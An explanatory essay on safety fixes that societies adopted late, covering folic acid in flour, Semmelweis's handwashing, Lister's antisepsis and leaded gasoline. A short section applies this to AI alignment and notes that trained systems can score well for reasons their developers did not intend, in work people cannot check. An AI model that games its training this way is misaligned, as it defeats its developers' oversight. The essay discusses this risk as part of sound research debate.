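# Safety problems with known fixes that societies solved late or not at all

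## What counts as a tractable safety problem, and how to date the delay

A safety problem is tractable when a workable fix exists and takes little money or effort compared with the harm it would prevent. Societies solve many such problems quickly, but few people write histories of them, so the famous delays make slow responses seem more common than they are. In 1847 a Vienna hospital had a chlorine handwash that sharply cut deaths after childbirth, but most obstetricians elsewhere went without one for years. Refiners kept putting lead in petrol, builders kept using asbestos, and NASA kept launching space shuttles with a flawed booster seal, in each case after people close to the work had evidence of the danger and some means of reducing it.

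A safety problem counts as tractable if it met three conditions at the time. People able to act had credible evidence of the danger. A remedy existed that worked with the tools and skills then available. And, on the evidence people had, the remedy's expense, side effects and inconvenience looked small beside the harm. Many tragedies don't qualify. A drug that doctors had good reason to think dangerous fails the third condition, even if it later turned out to be harmless. Rebuilding a city to survive a once-in-a-millennium flood may be wise, but it fails the same condition because it is so expensive.

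Hindsight is the main hazard in applying these tests. Once everyone knows the answer, people credit whoever guessed it first with foresight, judge those who hesitated as negligent, and forget the wrong guesses that seemed just as good at the time.

Measuring a delay requires three dates. The warning date is the year credible evidence of the danger became available to those able to act. The fix date is the year a workable remedy became available. The adoption date is the year the remedy became normal practice or law in the place under discussion. The adoption lag is the time from the fix date to the adoption date. It excludes the years between warning and fix because people who are still looking for a remedy are not neglecting one.

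### Folic acid in flour

Folic acid, the synthetic form of the B vitamin folate, is a good example because the United States and the United Kingdom got the same trial result in the same month, but the UK is taking more than five times as long to add the vitamin to flour.

In the first weeks of pregnancy, the embryo forms a neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. If the tube fails to close, the baby has a neural tube defect. The most common are spina bifida, which can paralyze the legs and cause incontinence, and anencephaly, in which much of the brain never develops and the baby dies. Wald (2022), in *Folic acid and neural tube defects*, reports about 300,000 cases a year worldwide.

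Doctors had recognised neural tube defects long before anyone suspected a vitamin, so the warning date is early. The fix date is harder to set. In 1965 Elizabeth Hibbard and Richard Smithells, in Liverpool, reported that women with affected pregnancies more often showed signs of folate deficiency. In 1980 Smithells and his colleagues published a study of women who had already had one affected pregnancy. The risk of a second was about one-seventh as high among those who took a multivitamin around conception as among those who did not. Wald and Sneddon (1991), in *Prevention of neural tube defects*, pointed out that the comparison group consisted of women who were already pregnant or had declined to take part, and women who volunteer to take vitamins may well eat better and have a lower risk anyway. A Cardiff team published a randomised trial in 1981, but it included only 111 women. There were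 two affected pregnancies among the 60 women assigned to folic acid and four among the other 51.

Neural tube defects had other suspected causes. In 1972 J. H. Renwick proposed that women could usually prevent the defects by avoiding a substance in certain potatoes. A government could have acted on his idea quickly and cheaply, but as far as anyone now knows, doing so would not have prevented any defects. There was also good reason to doubt the folate theory, because the UK had one of the highest rates of neural tube defects in the world and nobody thought its people were unusually short of folate.

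So dating the fix to 1965 or 1980 gives credit for a guess that later proved right. The Medical Research Council (MRC), the UK's public funder of medical research, agreed to pay for a large trial, but critics objected. Wald, who led the trial, recalls that some thought it useless because a simple vitamin deficiency could not cause such defects, while others thought it unnecessary because the mere chance that vitamins worked was enough to decide policy. Both groups called it unethical, and at one point the MRC withheld the money.

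The trial began in July 1983 and enrolled 1,817 women at 33 centres in seven countries, who had all had an affected pregnancy and were planning another. The researchers assigned them at random to folic acid, a mixture of seven other vitamins, both, or neither. This factorial design let them test both treatments on the same women, by comparing everyone who got folic acid with everyone who did not, and then doing the same for the other vitamins. Each woman took a capsule a day until the twelfth week of pregnancy, and neither she nor her doctor knew what was in it. The folic acid capsules held 4 milligrams, the larger of the two doses used in earlier studies, because a negative result at the smaller dose would not have shown whether the larger one worked.

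By April 1991 the researchers could classify the outcome of 1,195 pregnancies. There were 6 neural tube defects among 593 pregnancies in the folic acid groups (1.0%) and 21 among 602 in the other groups (3.5%). The relative risk, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.28, so folic acid prevented an estimated 72% of cases (95% confidence interval 29% to 88%). The other vitamins had no significant effect. With the 27th case, the running total crossed a boundary for stopping early, and the monitoring committee recommended ending the trial. Early stopping tends to exaggerate a benefit, but correcting for it raised the relative risk only to 0.33.

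A trial of this size could not detect rare harms, as Wald and Sneddon acknowledged, and 4 milligrams a day is far more than anyone was likely to get from bread. The women had also had a previous affected pregnancy, which put them at about ten times the usual risk. Over 95% of affected pregnancies occur in women with no such history, so it was unclear whether the result applied to them. Wald and Sneddon argued that every woman who has a second affected pregnancy must have had a first, and it would be odd if the two had separate causes. A Hungarian trial, *Prevention of the first occurrence of neural-tube defects by periconceptional vitamin supplementation* (1992), tested this directly. Its result agreed, though Wald considers it inconclusive on its own because it included only six affected pregnancies and the tablet contained several vitamins. Even with these questions open, the 1991 paper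 suggested adding folic acid to staple foods, so 1991 is the sensible date for the fix.

Governments tried advice first. The US Public Health Service recommended in 1992 that all women of childbearing age consume 400 micrograms of folic acid a day, as AgResearch Magazine's *Foods To Be Fortified With Folic Acid* recounts, and the British Department of Health issued a recommendation the same year. But the neural tube closes about two weeks after the first missed period, so a woman who starts taking folic acid once she knows she is pregnant has nearly always started too late. Six years after the British advice, 42% of women at one hospital had taken supplements before pregnancy, according to a figure cited by Bestwick, Huttly, Morris and colleagues (2014) in *Prevention of Neural Tube Defects*. Wald reports that the share was one in three in their own survey of nearly half a million women.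 Advice that most of its audience does not follow is hard to count as adoption, so the date to look for is when fortification became compulsory.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed new rules for folic acid in food on 14 October 1993, according to FDA (1996). It published the requirement to add folic acid to enriched flour and other grain products on 5 March 1996. *Food Standards* (FDA, 1996), a notice correcting that rule, confirms the effective date of 1 January 1998. The American adoption lag is about six and a half years.

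In the United Kingdom, a government advisory committee recommended fortifying flour with folic acid in 2000. The Scientific Advisory Committee on Nutrition recommended it again in 2006, according to the food research company Campden BRI, and ministers announced in 2021 that they would go ahead. The UK government's *The Bread and Flour (Amendment) (England) Regulations 2024* (2024) require 0.25 milligrams of folic acid in every 100 grams of flour milled from common wheat from 13 December 2026, with exemptions for wholemeal flour and very small mills. Regulations before the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, set the same date, and Scotland has the same end-of-2026 deadline, according to Food Standards Scotland's *Bread and flour to be fortified with folic acid*. The government's guidance, *Folic acid*, updated in July 2026, still gives December. If the date holds, the British lag will be a little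 over 35 years.

The fix appears to have been cheap relative to its benefits. British law has required millers to add nutrients to white flour since the 1940s, and the regulations add folic acid to a table that already listed calcium, iron, thiamin and niacin. The only overall British figures to hand are from a government estimate of £85 million in costs and £683 million in benefits, cited by an opponent, Craig, in *Reality behind the claim folic acid could “save 200 babies”*. She objects that £571 million of the benefit is a notional value placed on quality of life, and that most of the roughly 200 cases avoided each year would otherwise have ended in termination, with only 31 live births among them. Both objections to the headline figure are fair, but without the £571 million, the remaining £112 million in benefits still exceeds the cost.

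Side effects are the harder part of the cost test, and the British hesitation over them had some basis. A shortage of vitamin B12 causes both anaemia and nerve damage. Folic acid can correct the anaemia while the nerve damage continues, so a doctor may miss the diagnosis. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) cautioned physicians about this at the 4-milligram dose. In 1998 the American Institute of Medicine set an upper limit of 1 milligram a day for everyone, because high doses might also harm the nerves directly. Wald argues that this limit rested on an arithmetical error. The institute counted over a hundred cases of nerve damage at high doses and only eight at low doses, without dividing by the number of patients. By his count, the damage appeared in 147 of 279 patients on the high dose (53%) and in 8 of 12 on the low dose (67%). The error went unnoticed until 2018. The British government's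 toxicology committee accepted the correction in 2019, but still held that folic acid can delay the diagnosis of B12 deficiency. Wald regards that worry as obsolete, since doctors can now measure B12 directly.

Wald advocates much heavier fortification, and his impatience shows, but the evidence did move in his favour. In 1993, a British official could give a respectable reason for waiting. By 2006, two official committees had backed fortification and Americans had been eating fortified bread for eight years. *Prevention of Neural Tube Defects in Europe* reports that after fortification, spina bifida and anencephaly fell from 0.76 to 0.56 per 1,000 births in the United States, and neural tube defects fell from 1.58 to 0.86 per 1,000 in Canada. Such comparisons cannot rule out other causes, but these are consistent with the trial's results. Wald knows of no country that has stopped fortification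 after starting it.

Some of the resistance had little to do with evidence. Opponents object to dosing a whole population for the sake of a few, and a petition making this argument has 60,000 signatures, according to LBC's *What is folic acid and why is it being added to bread?* British millers supported a legal requirement but mostly did not add folic acid voluntarily, because a firm that added it alone would have a cost, however small, that its competitors did not.

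The choice of fix date changes the length of each country's lag but not the gap between them. If the Cardiff trial was sufficient evidence, the count starts in 1981 and both the British and American lags grow by ten years. A stricter standard might start it at the American rollout in 1998, which cuts the British lag to just under 29 years and the American one to zero. Differences in scientific knowledge cannot explain the gap, because both countries had the same evidence. Australia and New Zealand are a similar pair. They jointly approved compulsory fortification in 2007, and Australia had it fully in place by 2009. Thurston, Borman and Bower (2023) write in *Mandatory fortification with folic acid for the prevention of neural tube defects* that industry lobbying led the New Zealand government to withdraw at the last minute. It did not approve fortification again until 2021.

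### Why ask this about AI

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is watching it. This is a problem because developers train a modern system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a vast number of internal numbers until the system's outputs score well, and a system can score well for reasons other than those its developers intended. Today, people can often catch the fault by reading through what the system did. Researchers disagree very widely about how hard alignment will be once systems do work that people cannot check.

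Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drew a scale of difficulty that has become a common reference point in this argument. It runs from "trivial" to "impossible", with three marks in between. The first is the steam engine, which engineers made safe piecemeal over generations of hard work while boilers went on exploding. The second is the Apollo programme, an enormous effort towards a single goal. The third is P versus NP, a famous mathematical question about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Nobody knows how to settle it, and a bigger budget might not help. Some people read the marks as amounts of total effort and others as kinds of safety problem, so two people who both say "steam engine" may mean different things.

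The history of flour bears on what would happen if aligning AI turns out to be fairly easy, though not on how hard it is. Suppose we live in an easy-alignment world, where known or readily found methods are enough to align very capable AI if they are used. The problem then has a fix date, but the methods might still require extra computing power or time, or lose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) its lead over a rival. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, does not expect developers to fail in such a world, while the writer Michael Dickens thinks they would unless they and governments start to take the risk more seriously. They disagree about the adoption lag, that is, whether the companies that build these systems would use the fix in time, or at all.

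## Handwashing and antiseptic surgery, 1847 to the 1890s

Handwashing is the standard example of a cheap fix that experts refused. The Hungarian obstetrician Ignaz Semmelweis found a remedy for childbed fever that worked, and many obstetricians elsewhere went without it for decades, but his own hospital seems to have kept it after he left. Loudon (2005), in *Semmelweis and his thesis*, sums up a popular story that he does not believe, in which Semmelweis was the first to find that the disease was contagious, his discovery virtually ended it, and his colleagues' hostility drove him to madness and an early death. In the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis' studies of death in childbirth*, Loudon calls most twentieth-century claims about Semmelweis "sheer nonsense".

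### The two Vienna clinics

Childbed fever, or puerperal fever, is an infection that enters through the birth canal around delivery and can spread to the blood. It was fairly rare at first at the Vienna General Hospital, where the median yearly death rate from 1784 to 1822 was 0.8%, according to figures recalculated by Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*. In 1823 Johann Klein became professor of obstetrics, and dissection became part of the students' training. Students practised internal examinations on women who had just died and often went straight from the morgue to the maternity ward, according to Noakes, Borresen and colleagues (2007), in *Semmelweis and the aetiology of puerperal sepsis 160 years on*. By 1842 the death rate had reached 12.1%.

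The maternity hospital split into two clinics in 1833. Their death rates were similar until 1840, when an imperial decree sent all the male medical students to the First Clinic and all the trainee midwives to the Second. The midwives did not attend autopsies. The clinics admitted women on different days of the week, so the main difference between them was who examined the patients. Semmelweis reported in *Etiology* that the First Clinic's death rate averaged three times the Second's over six years and was five times as high in 1846.

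The comparison had flaws. The First Clinic had such a bad reputation that women tried to time their arrival to avoid it, and Stang and colleagues suspect that healthier women succeeded more often, which would exaggerate the gap. But when the fever was at its worst, the First Clinic moved its sick women to other wards and did not count their deaths, which made the gap look smaller.

Semmelweis became Klein's assistant in July 1846 and at first did not know what was causing the deaths. He had women give birth on their sides, as they did in the Second Clinic. According to an 1849 account translated in Kadar and Croft's *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (2020), the authorities had already swapped the two clinics' wards, but the deaths continued in the First Clinic's new rooms. In October, Franz Breit, who seldom went to the morgue, replaced Semmelweis for five months. The First Clinic's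 death rate, which had averaged 11.3% since 1840, dropped to 4.9%. In April 1847, the first full month after Semmelweis returned, it was 18.3%. Semmelweis dissected regularly, and he later wrote that only God knew how many women had died early because of him.

That March, Jakob Kolletschka, the professor of forensic medicine, had died after a scalpel cut him during an autopsy. The findings in his body matched those in the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that decaying matter from corpses had entered Kolletschka's blood through the cut, and that doctors' hands were carrying the same matter into women in labour.

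Nobody yet knew that bacteria caused the disease, and Semmelweis chose chlorine because it removed the smell of the morgue from the hands. From May 1847 he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution and scrub their fingernails with a brush before entering the maternity ward. Between patients they still used only soap and water. In October the staff began their rounds with a woman who had an infected cancer of the uterus, and eleven of the twelve women they examined after her caught the fever. Semmelweis then required washing with chlorine before every examination.

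Pierre La Rochelle and Anne-Sophie Julien (2013), in a commentary for the James Lind Library, compared the First Clinic's monthly death rates from January 1841 to May 1847 with those from June 1847 to February 1849. The average fell from 10.65% to 1.98%, a risk ratio of 5.38. A plain before-and-after comparison treats each month as independent, but bad months came in runs and winters were worse than summers. La Rochelle and Julien therefore fitted a time-series model:

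MRₜ = B·Hₜ + AR·MRₜ₋₁ + MA·Eₜ₋₁₂ + Eₜ

MRₜ is the death rate in month t, and Hₜ is 0 before the washing began and 1 afterwards. The second term carries over part of the previous month's rate, the third carries over part of the random error from the same month a year earlier, and Eₜ is the new random error. The coefficient B is the effect of washing after accounting for those patterns. The estimate was a drop of 8.87 percentage points, or about one death fewer for every 11 women (p = 0.0042). The standard error was 3.1 points, so a drop of anywhere from about 3 to 15 points is consistent with the data.

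No such model can rule out the effect of some other change in the same month, but the results can be checked against the Second Clinic, which was staffed by midwives. In 1848, the only full calendar year of washing under Semmelweis, both clinics had a death rate of 1.3%. With washing, the death rate in the doctors' clinic had fallen to that of the midwives' clinic, as his explanation predicted.

### After Semmelweis

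In March 1849 Semmelweis's contract ran out and the hospital refused to reappoint him. Carl Braun, who opposed Semmelweis's theory for the rest of his own career, replaced him as assistant. In the usual account, Braun stopped the handwashing and deaths rose again.

Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, checked this against the monthly figures. They calculated how many women would have died between April 1849 and December 1853 at a death rate of 2.19%, the rate for the whole period of washing under Semmelweis. The actual number was 66 higher (95% confidence interval 11 to 122). If mortality had returned to its 1846 level of 13.69%, the excess would have been 2,208. Braun's rate works out at about 2.5%. In his best twelve months it was 1.18%, slightly lower than Semmelweis's 1.30% in 1848, though a gap that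 small could be chance.

Semmelweis blamed Braun for 317 avoidable deaths, a figure he calculated using 1848, his own best year, as the standard. Jadraque and Carter point out that by the same standard, Semmelweis was responsible for 57 avoidable deaths.

Noakes and colleagues had argued the opposite, that Braun stopped enforcing handwashing once Semmelweis left for Budapest in October 1850 and that mortality in both clinics then began to rise. But their own statistical test found no significant difference between the later death rates and those of 1847 to 1849. Jadraque and Carter also accuse them of misreading their own graph, in which mortality fell between Braun's appointment and Semmelweis's departure.

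One of Noakes and colleagues' figures deserves more attention than Jadraque and Carter give it. Between 1850 and 1858, the First Clinic's yearly death rate reached as high as 9.1%. The rate was low through the end of 1853, when Jadraque and Carter's count stops, so the rise presumably came later. Braun was no longer assistant by then, and he did not return as professor until 1856. The Second Clinic also had a year at 6.2%, so the problem may not have been confined to the doctors.

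Death rates also cannot show how people washed their hands. Braun claimed that between 1849 and 1852 he had the washing strictly monitored, even in the Second Clinic. He also wrote that no student who had touched a corpse should examine a woman on the same day, and he improved the ventilation. Semmelweis said that Braun had given up chlorine and merely advised students to stay away from patients if their hands still smelled. Some of the low mortality may therefore have come from keeping students who had handled corpses off the ward. Either way, Vienna kept the essential part of the fix for nearly five years after Semmelweis lost his job, and may have become less strict afterwards.

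### What his colleagues rejected

Braun did not accept that childbed fever had only one cause. Doctors of the time defined a disease by its symptoms or by the damage they found at autopsy, and they assumed that the same disease could arise in many ways. Braun listed 30 possible causes of childbed fever. "Cadaverous infection" was number 28, though he gave it nearly a third of his discussion. Semmelweis defined childbed fever as the fever that follows the absorption of decaying animal matter, so a fever with any other origin was not childbed fever. One early critic called this a verbal trick. According to Carter, in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the rise of germ theory*, nearly everyone who responded to Semmelweis explicitly rejected his assumption about causes, including those whom historians count as his supporters.

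This is a case of theory conflict, in which people resist a fix, or the reasoning behind it, because it contradicts the accepted explanation of the harm. In Vienna, doctors mostly resisted the reasoning. Braun listed 30 causes of childbed fever, and he could use chlorine against the 28th while still believing in the other 29.

Kadar and Croft think the main objection was instead that the fall in deaths after the washing began didn't prove the washing was responsible, since epidemics of childbed fever were known to come and go. An 1850 editorial in the *Gazette médicale de Paris* accepted that deaths had fallen but made this objection, as did Klein. It was a fair point for a reader in Paris. The First Clinic's death rate had dropped to about 1% in February 1847, when nobody was using chlorine. The first published announcement, by Semmelweis's friend Ferdinand von Hebra, had also exaggerated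 the improvement by using April and May 1847, two especially deadly months, as the "before" figure. Klein had less excuse, because he could compare the results with those of the midwives' clinic next door. Semmelweis tried to answer the objection by experimenting on rabbits, some of which developed the disease when he exposed them to decaying matter.

Many historians blame Josef Skoda, a senior colleague who lectured on the discovery in October 1849 and named only corpses as the source of infection. Obstetricians who never dissected could conclude that the finding did not apply to them. Kadar and Croft reply that Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg, had published a fuller version six months earlier, including a case in which a midwife infected many women with one dirty sponge. The information was therefore in print, but this does not show that many people had read it. Noakes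 and colleagues cite the historian John Waller, who notes that maternity hospitals in Britain and France seldom had a morgue, so the theory seemed to apply only to Vienna. Skoda's narrow version probably did some harm.

Faculty politics explain why Semmelweis lost his job better than they explain what happened to handwashing. Skoda and other younger professors were fighting Klein for influence in the medical school, and Jadraque and Carter, following the historian Erna Lesky, say they used Semmelweis's success against Klein. It was also just after the revolutions of 1848, in which Hungarians had risen against the Habsburgs, and Klein was close to the court. Semmelweis made matters worse by publishing little before his book appeared in 1861. *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (Sinclair 1909), a biography that champions him, says it was his duty to publish ten years sooner. He left it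 to friends, mostly young foreign doctors, to spread the idea through conversation and private letters.

### Childbed fever outside Vienna

Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen in 1795 and Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston in 1843 had already suspected that birth attendants carried childbed fever from one woman to the next. In Dublin, obstetricians already washed their hands and did not go to autopsies before entering the labour ward, and fewer of their patients died than in Vienna. When Semmelweis's findings reached Edinburgh, the obstetrician James Young Simpson took them for the contagion theory that British doctors already held. Sinclair recounts that Simpson admitted the mistake after a visitor from Vienna explained the difference in 1851. British doctors therefore had less to learn from Vienna than the popular story implies, although not all who believed in contagion disinfected their hands with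 chlorine.

American doctors also learned of Semmelweis's evidence early. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a notice published in January 1852, called it "overwhelming testimony" that doctors and attendants carried the disease between patients. Three years later, the Philadelphia physician Morris still described contagion as a "much mooted question" in *On the Contagion of Puerperal Fever*. By 1875, an article called *The Contagion of Puerperal Fever* treated poison carried on the examining finger as an accepted cause of the disease.

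Antiseptic practice took longer still to become routine. At an 1889 meeting reported in *Chicago Medical Society*, a speaker dated the first strict antiseptic midwifery to 1870 and cited a maternity pavilion where 785 women gave birth in 1883 without a death from childbed fever. So the adoption lag was zero in Semmelweis's clinic and something like 30 to 40 years in much of the rest of the profession, which by then was mostly following Joseph Lister.

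Even Semmelweis could not always prevent the fever. The death rate at his hospital in Budapest was usually low, but it rose in 1857 and 1858. He blamed dirty bed linen, because the hospital had given the laundry to the cheapest contractor.

### Lister's carbolic acid

Lister was a surgeon at the Glasgow Royal Infirmary. In the 1860s infection killed up to half of patients who had major operations, and surgeons thought pus was a normal part of healing. Lister read Louis Pasteur's evidence that microorganisms cause fermentation and decay, and suspected that they also infected wounds. He knew that Carlisle had used carbolic acid to remove the smell of sewage, so he tried it on his patients.

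*Slow Ideas* (Gawande, 2013) describes how surgeons using Lister's method soaked their hands, instruments and even catgut stitches in carbolic acid solution, and cleaned the wound with it. Lister later added a device that sprayed an antiseptic mist over the patient throughout the operation. Afterwards, the surgeon covered the wound with carbolic dressings. Because everything that touched the patient had to be treated with the acid, a surgeon who skipped a step could fail and conclude that the method didn't work.

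In 1867 Lister reported eleven cases of compound fracture, in which the broken bone pierces the skin, with two deaths, an excellent result for the time. He gave no comparative statistics until 1870, when he reported 16 deaths in 35 amputations (about 45%) before he began using antiseptics and 6 in 40 (15%) afterwards. He admitted that the numbers were small.

Ulrich Tröhler (2014), writing for the James Lind Library, reviewed the dispute that followed and found that Lister's critics had some good grounds for doubt. For amputations of the arm, Lister's figures amount to 7 deaths in 12 operations before antisepsis and 1 in 12 after. He left out 1865 because, he said, the records were imperfect. The death rate for such operations across the whole infirmary was only 9% that year, and Tröhler suspects that Lister used the records as a pretext. The infirmary's death rate had also varied widely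 for decades, from under 30% around 1845 to peaks of 65% to 75% in the 1850s, and Lister had started just after a period of high mortality.

From 1867 to 1869, Lister's own death rate fell while the rate for the infirmary as a whole rose to between 34% and 60%. This is some evidence in Lister's favor, because a lull in the local epidemics would have helped his colleagues as well. But a dozen operations on each side is weak evidence, and Lister chose which years to report.

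Some opponents of Lister's method were stubborn. Thomas Nunneley, a senior surgeon in Leeds, attacked it in 1869 and admitted he had never tried it. Others had a rival method. Lawson Tait, who operated on the ovaries, relied on strict cleanliness and plain water. In 1882 he reported 100 operations done without any of Lister's procedures, with three deaths. He also tried weaker and weaker carbolic solutions and said patients recovered most easily when he used none. His comparisons were no more rigorous than Lister's, but a surgeon who followed him was not neglecting a known fix.

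*The Lancet* repeatedly proposed testing antisepsis in one ward of a teaching hospital and comparing it with the other wards. Tröhler found no sign that anyone took up the proposal in that form. In 1879 William Savory, a leading London surgeon, was still complaining that Lister had not produced comparative statistics. Lister thought statistics could prove anything or nothing, and he kept publishing case histories.

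American surgeons were also slow to adopt antiseptic methods. In 1876 Lister toured the United States for two months, lecturing in Philadelphia, Boston and New York. *Joseph Lister and his 1876 tour of America (2013)* calls the visit a turning point, but practice took years to change. Gawande quotes a surgeon who trained at Massachusetts General Hospital two decades after Lister's first papers. Surgeons there soaked their instruments in carbolic acid, but they barely washed their hands, reused unsterilised sea sponges and operated in black frock coats stiff with old blood.

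Asepsis finally became routine. It keeps germs out of the operation with heat-sterilised instruments, gowns and gloves, and needs no acid spray. Tröhler, drawing on the historian Michael Worboys, traces it to the cleanliness school as well as to Lister's method, which older accounts treat as its source. In his view there was no sudden revolution, and Lister's followers invented that story after 1880. Death rates after arm amputations in Glasgow fell only gradually, to around 15% by 1895, while wages and nutrition were also improving. If the fix is dated to 1867 and its adoption to around 1890, the lag is a little over 20 years, but surgeons spent much of that time working out which parts of the fix mattered.

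### Why ether spread faster

Ether anaesthesia spread within months. On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton used it at Massachusetts General Hospital on a man with a tumour in his jaw. On 18 November the surgeon Henry Jacob Bigelow published a report. By mid-December surgeons in Paris and London were using ether, and by the following June it had reached most regions of the world. Gawande says that within seven years almost every hospital in America and Britain had adopted anaesthesia.

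He considers and rejects several explanations for the difference. Anaesthesia and antisepsis were both potentially profitable, since patients would pay to avoid death as well as pain. Both contradicted existing beliefs. Both were also difficult to use. Early inhalers needed constant adjustment, and too much chloroform, the main alternative to ether, could kill. He attributes the difference to two other factors. Pain was visible and immediate, while germs were invisible and did their damage days later. Anaesthesia also made the surgeon's work easier, because the patient stopped screaming and thrashing, whereas carbolic acid burned the surgeon's hands.

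Tröhler's history supports the second point well. British surgeons complained that Lister's method was cumbersome, expensive and slow, and many preferred gentler alternatives. The first point needs a slight change. Surgeons could see pus and corpses but not the benefit of carbolic acid, because some patients had always recovered without it and some still died with it. Later sections call this an invisible benefit. A surgeon could judge ether from a single operation, but judging Lister's method required a fair comparison of many patients, which nobody provided. Semmelweis had come closer, because his hospital counted deaths every month in two clinics that differed in a way that made comparing them informative.

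Gawande is probably too quick to dismiss conflict with existing theories as a reason for the delay. Surgeons in continental Europe, particularly the Germans and Swiss, accepted Lister's ideas more readily than the British did. Tröhler suggests that they were more comfortable with ideas from the laboratory, and some had already seen French and Italian colleagues use carbolic acid on wounds. Gawande's two differences, that the acid burned surgeons' hands and that germs were invisible, applied equally in Germany and Britain, so they cannot explain why the British took longer.

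## Leaded gasoline, 1921 to 2021

Unlike poor hand hygiene, leaded gasoline made several companies a fortune. In 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM) discovered that a lead compound made gasoline work better in car engines. The fuel went on sale in 1923, after scientists had warned that its exhaust might poison the public. The last country to sell it for cars ran out in 2021. How much of that century counts as delay depends on what drivers could have used instead.

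### Engine knock and the alternatives to lead

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air in a cylinder and lights it with a spark. Higher compression gets more power out of each gallon, but too much makes some of the mixture explode by itself before the flame reaches it. This is called knock, and it makes a pinging noise, wastes power and can damage the engine. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock. Low-octane fuel knocks at lower compression, which limits how efficient an engine can be.

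Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, and his assistant Thomas Midgley had been looking for a remedy for engine knock since 1916. According to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994), some candidates, such as ethanol and benzene, had to make up between a tenth and a half of the fuel. Tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, needed only 2 to 4 grams per gallon. It breaks down in the hot cylinder into fine particles that interrupt the chemical reactions that cause knock. The lead then leaves through the exhaust.

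In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could stop engine knock. In *ETHYL*, Kovarik (2005) uses company papers to show that Midgley knew this was false. In a 1922 paper Midgley had described alcohol and benzene as known remedies for knock, and a 1925 US government report found that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol blends. Standard Oil of New Jersey, GM's partner in the lead business, sold a benzene blend so well established around Baltimore and Washington that the company could not replace it with leaded fuel. Refiners were also starting to make higher-octane gasoline by cracking, which uses heat to break heavy oil molecules into lighter ones.

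The relative cost of lead and alcohol is harder to settle. Enough tetraethyl lead to treat a gallon of gasoline cost a penny. The Ford Motor Company, GM's rival, reported that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. At that price, the alcohol in a 10 to 20% blend would have added one to four cents a gallon, minus the price of the gasoline it replaced. Ford's figure may be too low. Kovarik argues that the alternatives were real, but acknowledges in *Special motives for new fuels* that ethanol cost more than leaded gasoline from the 1920s through the 1980s.

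Alcohol supply was also a problem. Standard Oil officials expected sales of 15 billion gallons of gasoline in a year, so even a 10% blend would have taken 1.5 billion gallons of alcohol. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, explains that nobody could yet make alcohol cheaply from wood or straw, so distillers mostly used food crops. Benzene, another of the proposed remedies, is poisonous and freezes at about 5°C. Kettering claimed that the other remedies could not treat "the great volume" of ordinary gasoline, which was a narrower claim than Midgley's and at least arguable.

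GM had a reason to prefer lead to alcohol because it could patent the use of tetraethyl lead, while anyone could mix alcohol into gasoline. In 1923 Midgley calculated that the company could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Patents cannot be the whole explanation, because Kettering and Midgley had also patented a blend of half benzene and half gasoline. But tetraethyl lead was much easier to control and ship than benzene, since each gallon of gasoline needed only a few grams of it.

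In 1925 no single substitute could have replaced lead across the country at the same price. But Americans had been driving without lead only two years earlier, and they could have continued to do so while someone tested lead properly, if they accepted somewhat weaker engines or slightly more expensive fuel. That makes 1925 a reasonable fix date, though a reader who gives more weight to the supply problem could put it decades later.

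### The refinery poisonings and the 1925 conference

In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service to warn that leaded gasoline was a serious menace and that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. An official there wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year and recommended relying on the industry's data. When the Surgeon General, who heads the service, asked the chemical company DuPont about the danger, Midgley answered that the companies had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, found this correspondence in government archives.

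GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust from leaded gasoline. The first agreement left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. In June 1924 GM gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had formed to sell the additive, gained the right to approve them.

In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 people who worked in one unit of Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, died, and 35 more suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Kovarik describes workers squeezing semi-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots and breathing the vapour. Workers at a DuPont plant in the same state called it "the House of the Butterflies" because so many of them hallucinated insects. Midgley blamed careless workers and washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in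 front of reporters, although he had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines reported that a dangerous build-up of lead in the streets seemed unlikely. Critics, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, pointed out that the bureau's researchers had kept the animal cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate, as it would on a street.

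The poisonings had proved that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill the people who made it. The question at the conference the Surgeon General called in Washington on 20 May 1925 was whether a thousandfold dilution would also harm people who breathed the exhaust, which the poisonings had not shown. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said the country should not give it up just because some animals had died in some experiments. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Henry Vaughan, the president of the American Public Health Association, saw nothing in large cities' death and illness figures to justify a ban. The organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives but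 ruled the subject out at the last minute, and the conference ended after a day.

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of university experts. The committee reviewed a study of 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers who used leaded fuel, similar men who did not, and factory workers who handled lead dust. None of the men had been around leaded gasoline for much more than two years. Seven months after the conference, it reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline if suitable regulations controlled its distribution and use.

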